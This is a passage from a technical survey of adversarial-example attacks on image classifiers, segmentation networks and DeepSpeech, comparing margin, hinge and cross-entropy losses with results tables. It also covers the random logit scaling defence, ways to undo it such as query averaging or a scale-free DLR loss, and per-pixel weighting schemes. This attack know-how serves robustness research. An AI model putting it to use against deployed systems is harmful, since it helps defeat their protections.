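In all eight configurations that Meunier and colleagues tested, the margin loss had the higher success rate, and in six it reduced the average number of queries by 9% to 32%. They called the results for the two losses "comparable and similar", which is fair for the success rates but understates the reduction in queries.

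The margin loss used with these evolution strategies was the difference between two probabilities, without logarithms. A hinge on that difference often failed in Carlini and Wagner's penalty attack, where its gradient was tiny at the start. But these strategies use only the ranking of the candidates, so small differences in loss don't matter unless rounding removes them.

For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin loss with cross-entropy on the target class. They found the margin loss less query-efficient, especially on ImageNet, but gave no figures. They suspect that the highest-scoring class other than the target keeps changing, so successive changes to the image tend to cancel out.

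Because the margin includes only the strongest rival, the attack can also reject useful changes. Suppose the target class has a logit of 0, one rival has 10, and nine others have 9.9. A square that lowers those nine by 1 leaves the gap between the target and the strongest rival at 10, so the margin attack rejects it. The same square improves the cross-entropy loss, which depends on every rival's logit. With cross-entropy, the L∞ attack reached a random target on all 1,000 Inception-v3 images, using 4,584 queries on average.

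*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) also uses the margin loss without a threshold for untargeted attacks and cross-entropy for targeted ones. Its attack keeps a group of candidates and moves each towards a weighted average of the group. The weights are exp(−αf), where f is the loss the attack minimises, so the size of the loss differences matters. At α = 1, a candidate whose loss is lower by 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of another. If the logits were ten times larger, it would get about 22,000 times the weight. The attack adjusts α as it runs, which should largely correct for a fixed difference in the scale of the logits.

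Roith and colleagues compared search methods under the same loss, but did not compare losses. On Inception-v3, their untargeted attack averaged 417 queries, compared with 1,388 for NES, which estimates gradients from random samples. In the targeted test, NES used fewer queries, averaging 10,164 compared with 14,478 for their attack.

### Randomly scaled logits

A defender can exploit the attacker's dependence on the gap. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a random number s. For each query, it draws a new s uniformly between 0.5 and an upper limit, such as 10 or 1,000. Because s is positive, the logits stay in the same order and the predicted label never changes, but the attacker sees a gap of s · m instead of m.

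Suppose the true gap for Square Attack's current image is 2, and the model multiplied it by s = 0.6, so the attacker recorded 1.2. A new square lowers the true gap to 1, but the model now multiplies it by s = 5. The attacker sees the gap rise from 1.2 to 5 and rejects the square.

The attack soon gets stuck on a value that came from an unusually small s. If that s was 0.5, a change that halves the true gap is accepted only when the new s is below 1. The chance of this is about 5% if s can go up to 10, and about 0.05% if it can go up to 1,000.

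The next table gives Square Attack's success rates under an L∞ limit of 0.05 and 10,000 queries. The noise defence adds random noise to the input, at the stronger of the two levels tested.

| Network | No defence | Input noise | Scaling, up to 10 | Scaling, up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 79.02% | 59.85% | 43.05% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 55.06% | 34.42% | 21.56% |
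| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.00% | 58.74% | 41.38% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100% | 75.45% | 59.55% | 48.52% |

Input noise also lowered the models' accuracy, by 0.5 to 4 percentage points, while scaling left it unchanged.

With the wider range, successful attacks averaged only 14 to 127 queries. Many probably succeeded through the stripes and the first few squares, which need little guidance from the scores. Scaling can't hide these successes because it doesn't change the sign of the gap. Accordingly, the defence was much weaker at an L∞ limit of 0.1, where Square Attack succeeded on 85.48% of images on ResNet-18 and 86.91% on ResNet-50. Results also varied by attack. On ResNet-18 with the wider range and the original limit, NES still succeeded 73.03% of the time, while Bandit succeeded 1.56% of the time.

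### The cost to calibration

Scaling makes the reported confidence less reliable. Dashtbani and colleagues measured ResNet-18's expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The error rose from 2.7% without the defence to 4.0% with scaling up to 10 and 4.5% with scaling up to 1,000. The stronger input noise also gave 4.5%.

The increase looks modest only because this network is so accurate. When s is in the hundreds, nearly every prediction has a reported confidence of about 100%, so the calibration error is about equal to the error rate. ResNet-18 was right 95.53% of the time, so its error rate was 4.47%, almost exactly the measured calibration error. On a model with 75% accuracy, the same defence would give a calibration error of about 25%.

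### Can an attacker undo the scaling?

One approach is to send the same image several times and average the scores. Dashtbani and colleagues tested this with Square Attack on ResNet-18. This table shows results for the weaker of the two input noise levels.

| Queries averaged | Scaling, up to 10 | Scaling, up to 1,000 | Input noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.48% | 36.34% | 56.76% |
| 10 | 55.48% | 42.53% | 82.70% |
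| 25 | 62.45% | 75.73% | 96.97% |
| 50 | 72.20% | 70.13% | 92.79% |
| 100 | 74.07% | 73.24% | 83.69% |

Averaging therefore weakens the defence considerably but does not defeat it. The standard deviation of s is 52% of its mean for the narrower range and 58% for the wider one. Averaging 100 scaled gaps reduces this to between 5% and 6%, which can still hide the small improvement from a single square. It also takes 100 queries per step, so an attacker with 10,000 queries can take only 100 steps.

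An attacker who knows how a defence distorts the scores may do better by adapting the attack to it. Dashtbani and colleagues showed this against AAA, an earlier defence that reshapes the attacker's loss into a wave. Their attack reverses direction after ten failed steps in a row, which raised Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-18 from 45.80% to 81.42%.

Random scaling has a similar weakness because it multiplies every logit in a response by the same factor s. DLR divides one logit difference by another, so s cancels. Square Attack could use DLR in line 4 and get a consistent loss from every query without averaging.

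Dashtbani and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence and receives the scaled logits, so their threat model covers this attack, but they did not test a scale-free loss. Such a loss should remove the randomness completely. It is still unknown how many queries the attack would then need, because DLR doesn't always rank images in the same order as the gap.

This attack would be harder if the model returned rounded probabilities instead of logits. For logits (6, 4, 1), the third class's probability rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic once the scaling factor s exceeds about 21. This never happens when s ranges up to 10, but when s ranges up to 1,000 it happens on about 98% of queries, so the attacker would have to repeat each query about 50 times to get one usable reading.

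## What does the threshold do when many outputs must change at once?

When one perturbation has to change thousands of decisions, a hinge at each position stops the attack from pushing on positions that have already changed, so it can concentrate on the rest. In a speech attack, a hinge for every frame, combined with other changes, more than halved the peak distortion. In image segmentation, ignoring changed pixels usually works much better than plain cross-entropy. But ignored pixels can drift back to the correct label, so the strongest recent attack reduces their weight at first and restores it later.

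A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or sky. An image from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, has about two million pixels. Each pixel has its own logit gap m_i, but all the gaps depend on the same perturbation. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* that two pixels can need opposite changes to the image, which can't happen when there is only one label to change.

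The simplest objective adds up the loss over all positions. Positions where the loss is steepest then have the most influence on the next step. For untargeted cross-entropy, these are the positions where the model is already most wrong. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, prove this with bounds on g, the gradient with respect to one pixel's K logits:

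K/(K − 1) · (1 − p_y)² ≤ ‖g‖² ≤ (1 − p_y) + (1 − p_y)²

Both bounds rise as the correct class's probability p_y falls. This does little harm in ordinary classification, because the attack has already succeeded by then, but in segmentation it draws effort away from the pixels that are still classified correctly.

The hinge version of the sum is Σ max(m_i, −κ). Each position stops contributing once it is κ past its own boundary.

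### A two-position example

Suppose there are two positions with two classes each, and the attacker controls a single number t, starting at 0:

- Position A: m = −5 + t
- Position B: m = 2 − t

At the start, A is wrong by 5 logits and B is still correct. Any t between 2 and 5 makes both wrong, so the attack should move right. A always pushes left and B always pushes right, and the table shows how strongly each pushes at t = 0.

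| Loss | Push from A | Push from B | A's share | Attack moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, κ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | right |
| Logit gap, no threshold | 1 | 1 | 50% | nowhere |
| Untargeted cross-entropy | 0.993 | 0.119 | 89% | left |
| Cross-entropy on correct positions only | 0 | 0.119 | 0% | right |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.007 | 0.105 | 6% | right |
| Targeted cross-entropy | 0.007 | 0.881 | 1% | right |

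Maximizing untargeted cross-entropy moves t away from the solution. The summed loss is 5.13 at the start. It rises to 8.01 at t = −3, where B is still correct, but falls to 3.44 at t = 3, where both positions are wrong. The sum of the plain gaps is −3 for every t, so it gives no direction. Targeted cross-entropy works because its slope shrinks at each position that reaches its target.

A small κ provides a safety margin, but a large κ brings back the conflict that the hinge was meant to remove. With κ = 1, the hinge sum is flat between t = 3 and t = 4, where both positions are wrong by at least one logit. If κ is above 1.5, no t can satisfy both thresholds. At κ = 5, position A contributes a gradient from the start, as it does with the plain gap.

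### A hinge for every frame of speech

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked the speech-to-text network DeepSpeech to make it transcribe recordings as phrases they chose. DeepSpeech divides audio into 50 frames per second and, for each frame, assigns a probability to each letter, the space and a blank symbol. The decoder merges repeated characters and then removes the blanks. Many character sequences can therefore produce the same phrase.

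The usual training loss, called CTC, is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all those sequences. Carlini and Wagner first used it as the attack loss, with a limit on loudness that they lowered after each success. Their attacks succeeded for all ten target phrases on each of 100 recordings. On average, the distortion's peak was 31 decibels below the recording's peak.

CTC keeps rewarding characters that are already right. If the target is "ABCD" and the network hears "ABCX", the attack continues to make the A more like an A, although only the X has to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced CTC with a hinge for each frame:

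‖δ‖₂² + Σ c_i · max(m_i, 0)

Here m_i compares the score of the frame's target character with that of the highest-scoring other character. The paper prints these two terms in the opposite order, which would reward the attack for lowering the target's score, but its explanation matches the version above. Each frame also has its own weight c_i. With a single weight, the large c needed for the hardest character would apply to all the others too.

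A hinge loss on each frame needs a target character for every frame, whereas CTC needs only the target phrase. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran a CTC attack first, fixed the character it produced for each frame, and continued optimising from that audio with the hinge loss. The average distortion fell from −31 to −38 decibels, which reduces the peak amplitude of the perturbation to about 45% of its earlier value.

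The improvement can't be attributed to the hinge alone, because the second attack also used separate weights and started from an adversarial example that already worked. The second attack also solved an easier problem. Its examples reliably fooled only a greedy decoder, which picks the most likely character in each frame. A beam-search decoder, which compares several sequences, often produced text close to the target but not identical.

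The hinge can also be written to allow more than one output at a position. To make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing, Carlini and Wagner let each frame be either a blank or a space, and compared the higher-scoring of the two with the highest-scoring other character. Producing an empty transcript took less distortion than producing a specific phrase, and the distortion stayed below −45 decibels.

### The smallest change that relabels an image

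*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar switch to each pixel. Its attack, DAG, assigns every pixel a random wrong label. At each step, it selects only the pixels that the network still classifies correctly and raises the wrong label's logit relative to the correct one. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures segmentation accuracy by dividing the overlap between a class's predicted and true regions by their combined area, then averaging over classes. On one network, DAG reduced mIoU from 65.5% to 4.1%. Randomly rearranging the same perturbation left mIoU at 65.5%, so the drop came from the perturbation's pattern rather than its size.

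Object detectors are harder to attack this way because they classify candidate boxes, and perturbing the image may produce new boxes that the attack did not target. DAG therefore attacks about 3,000 boxes per image instead of the usual 300, so that any new box is likely to be close to one whose classification it has already changed.

In *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) write DAG's loss as a sum of hinges with κ = 0. They note that DAG keeps adding gradients until enough pixels have changed and never tries to reduce the distortion. Their own attack, ALMA prox, extends ALMA to segmentation by giving every pixel its own constraint and penalty weight. Carlini and Wagner's image attack uses binary search to set a single penalty weight, but that method can't set two million weights, one for each pixel.

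ALMA prox adjusts each pixel's weight during the run, as ALMA does with its single weight. Its penalty becomes less steep beyond the boundary but never flat, so pixels that are already misclassified are still pushed slightly further. The attack also gradually drops the hardest 1% of pixels, because an image counts as a success once 99% of its pixels are misclassified.

The next table gives median L∞ distortion in brightness steps out of 255, for DeepLabV3+ networks on Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs. "Failed" means the attack failed on at least half the images. The goal of the targeted attacks was an all-background labeling on VOC and a fixed street layout on Cityscapes.

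| Attack | VOC, untargeted | Cityscapes, untargeted | VOC, targeted | Cityscapes, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 80.10 | failed | 0.37 | 3.49 |
| PGD, DLR | 7.22 | 17.75 | 0.62 | 8.37 |
| DAG | 5.69 | 6.30 | 4.21 | 11.34 |
| FMN | 0.46 | 1.97 | 0.42 | failed |
| PDPGD | 0.73 | 1.06 | 0.28 | 14.51 |
| ALMA prox | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 1.15 |

Both PGD attacks used the same number of steps and a binary search for the smallest distortion limit that worked. DLR needed far less distortion than cross-entropy for untargeted attacks, but cross-entropy needed less for targeted ones. The two-position example suggests that this is because untargeted cross-entropy puts its largest gradients on pixels that are already wrong, while targeted cross-entropy puts almost none on pixels that already have their target label.

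In untargeted attacks on Cityscapes, FMN has a low median perturbation size but fails on about 35% of the images. It averages its loss over all the pixels without a threshold, so the average can improve through pixels that are already misclassified while the rest stay correct. This may explain some of the failures, although FMN also differs from the other attacks in how it searches.

ALMA prox loses its lead on more robust networks. Croce and colleagues compared it with masked cross-entropy, which ignores pixels that are already misclassified, on 160 VOC images. The two performed similarly on an ordinary network. On an adversarially trained one, with perturbations limited to 32/255, masked cross-entropy caused 99% of the pixels in every image to be misclassified, while ALMA prox failed to do so on 77% of the images.

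### Six losses under a fixed budget

Under a fixed distortion limit, the attacker tries to make as many pixels wrong as possible. Several losses do this by weighting the cross-entropy of each pixel:

- **SegPGD**, by Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, starts with only the correct pixels and gradually raises the weight of the wrong ones until both groups count almost equally.
- **CosPGD**, by Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaces this two-way split with a smooth weight, the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct label.
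- **Masked cross-entropy** gives wrong pixels no weight.
- **Tsallis cross-entropy**, by Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by p_y^(1−q).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, another loss that Croce and colleagues tested, is a bounded measure of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. Its gradient also shrinks as p_y approaches zero, but slowly. In the two-position example, A would still get 30% of the push.

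In the Tsallis loss, q = 1 gives cross-entropy. At q = 0 the loss is 1 − p_y, which for two classes ranks images in the same order as the probability margin. Lowering q shifts the strongest push towards pixels that the model classifies correctly and confidently. The push peaks at roughly p_y = (1 − q)/(2 − q). The attack raises q from −2 to 1 during the run, so the peak moves from p_y = 0.75 to 0.

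Matyasko and colleagues tested all six losses with the same version of Auto-PGD, run for 300 steps. The table shows the percentage of pixels still classified correctly, so lower is better for the attacker. The networks are a PSPNet on Cityscapes and UPerNets on VOC and on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes. All three had some form of adversarial training. The last column shows each loss's average rank over 21 combinations of network and distortion limit.

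| Loss | Cityscapes, 1/255 | VOC, 4/255 | VOC, 12/255 | ADE20K, 4/255 | ADE20K, 12/255 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.9 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 70.5 | 70.5 | – |
| Cross-entropy | 16.2 | 89.0 | 53.1 | 57.5 | 13.2 | 5.95 |
| SegPGD | 12.4 | 88.7 | 35.9 | 55.9 | 5.3 | 4.05 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.8 | 88.7 | 38.4 | 55.9 | 4.8 | 3.71 |
| CosPGD | 3.0 | 88.8 | 34.6 | 55.9 | 3.9 | 2.81 |
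| Masked cross-entropy | 2.7 | 89.2 | 31.5 | 57.0 | 3.4 | 2.43 |
| Tsallis, changing q | 4.1 | 88.7 | 30.7 | 55.8 | 3.4 | 1.38 |

The choice of loss matters most at the larger limits. On VOC at 12/255, masking the misclassified pixels lowered accuracy by 21.6 points more than plain cross-entropy did. The Tsallis loss ranks first on average, but its lead over masked cross-entropy is often under a point, and it does slightly worse on the Cityscapes network.

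CosPGD's gap to masked cross-entropy shrank from 25 points to 3 in 2026, when every loss used the same optimiser. In Croce and colleagues' earlier test of the same VOC network at 12/255, CosPGD left 56.6% of pixels correct and masked cross-entropy left 31.5%. But CosPGD used ordinary PGD in that test, while masked cross-entropy used Auto-PGD and started with a larger distortion limit that was gradually reduced. Most of masked cross-entropy's apparent advantage therefore came from the search, or from differences in how the two teams implemented CosPGD.

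*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of segmentation and detection models, calls CosPGD the state-of-the-art attack for pixel-wise tasks. CosPGD ranks third on pixel accuracy and second on mIoU in the 2026 comparison.

No single loss exposes every weakness. On VOC at 12/255, the best fixed value of q left 31.5% of pixels correct, but taking the strongest result from several values left 27.2%. The best weights also depend on which metric the attacker uses. When Croce and colleagues gave pixels from rare classes more weight in masked cross-entropy, mIoU on this network fell from 10.3% to 6.7%, while pixel accuracy rose from 31.5% to 36.9%.

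None of these fixed-budget comparisons includes a hinge on the logit gap. Masked cross-entropy is the closest, because it stops at the same point as a hinge with κ = 0. Before that point, its gradient is smallest on the pixels where the model is most confident, while the hinge weights all pixels equally.

A hinge with κ = 0 would also avoid a jump in the loss, because it is already zero at the decision boundary. In a two-class model, a pixel's cross-entropy is 0.69 at the boundary, and masking drops it to zero once the pixel crosses. The masked sum that the attacker is trying to maximise therefore falls each time a pixel changes class. Croce and colleagues avoid this by masking only the gradient, since Auto-PGD uses the loss value to set its step size.

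### When changed positions drift back

A position with no gradient has no influence on the next step, so that step may make its prediction correct again. Gu and colleagues found that ignoring misclassified pixels throughout the attack worked poorly because some became correct again after a few steps. SegPGD therefore gradually restores their weight.

The risk seems greatest at small distortion limits. On VOC at 4/255, masked cross-entropy left slightly more pixels correct than plain cross-entropy, although it was a far stronger attack at 12/255. Croce and colleagues suggest that a small perturbation leaves most changed pixels close to the boundary, where they easily switch back, while a larger one pushes them well past it. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it by counting the pixels that switched back.

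One remedy is to keep raising the target's logit at each position until it leads by a safety margin, as a hinge with κ above 0 does. In their targeted attack, Metzen and colleagues similarly set a pixel's loss to zero only once its target class had a probability above 0.75. Every other class then has a probability below 0.25, so the target leads by at least log 3, or about 1.1 logits. In the two-position example, both positions could still succeed with a margin of 1.1.

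A margin can add a lot of distortion if the example has to survive noise. Carlini and Wagner made their speech examples withstand random noise at −30 decibels by combining high confidence with optimisation over many noise samples. This raised the distortion by about 10 decibels, roughly tripling its amplitude.

The other remedy is to give each position a weight that changes during the attack. ALMA prox raises a pixel's weight again if its correct label returns, and the Tsallis attack ends with ordinary cross-entropy, which gives misclassified pixels a large weight. The best order in which to attack pixels is unsettled. The Tsallis attack starts with pixels where the model is confident, while *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) starts with correctly classified pixels where the model is least confident and then spreads to more stable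 ones. The erosion attack is designed for training robust networks, and the 2026 comparison of six losses does not include it.

Attacks without gradients face the same problem. *SegPAR* (2026) trains an agent to choose which pixels to alter, using only the labels the network returns. Rewarding every changed label would also reward the agent when a misclassified pixel becomes correct again or moves from one wrong label to another. *SegPAR* instead compares each pixel's label with its original prediction, so a pixel that switches back doesn't count as progress.
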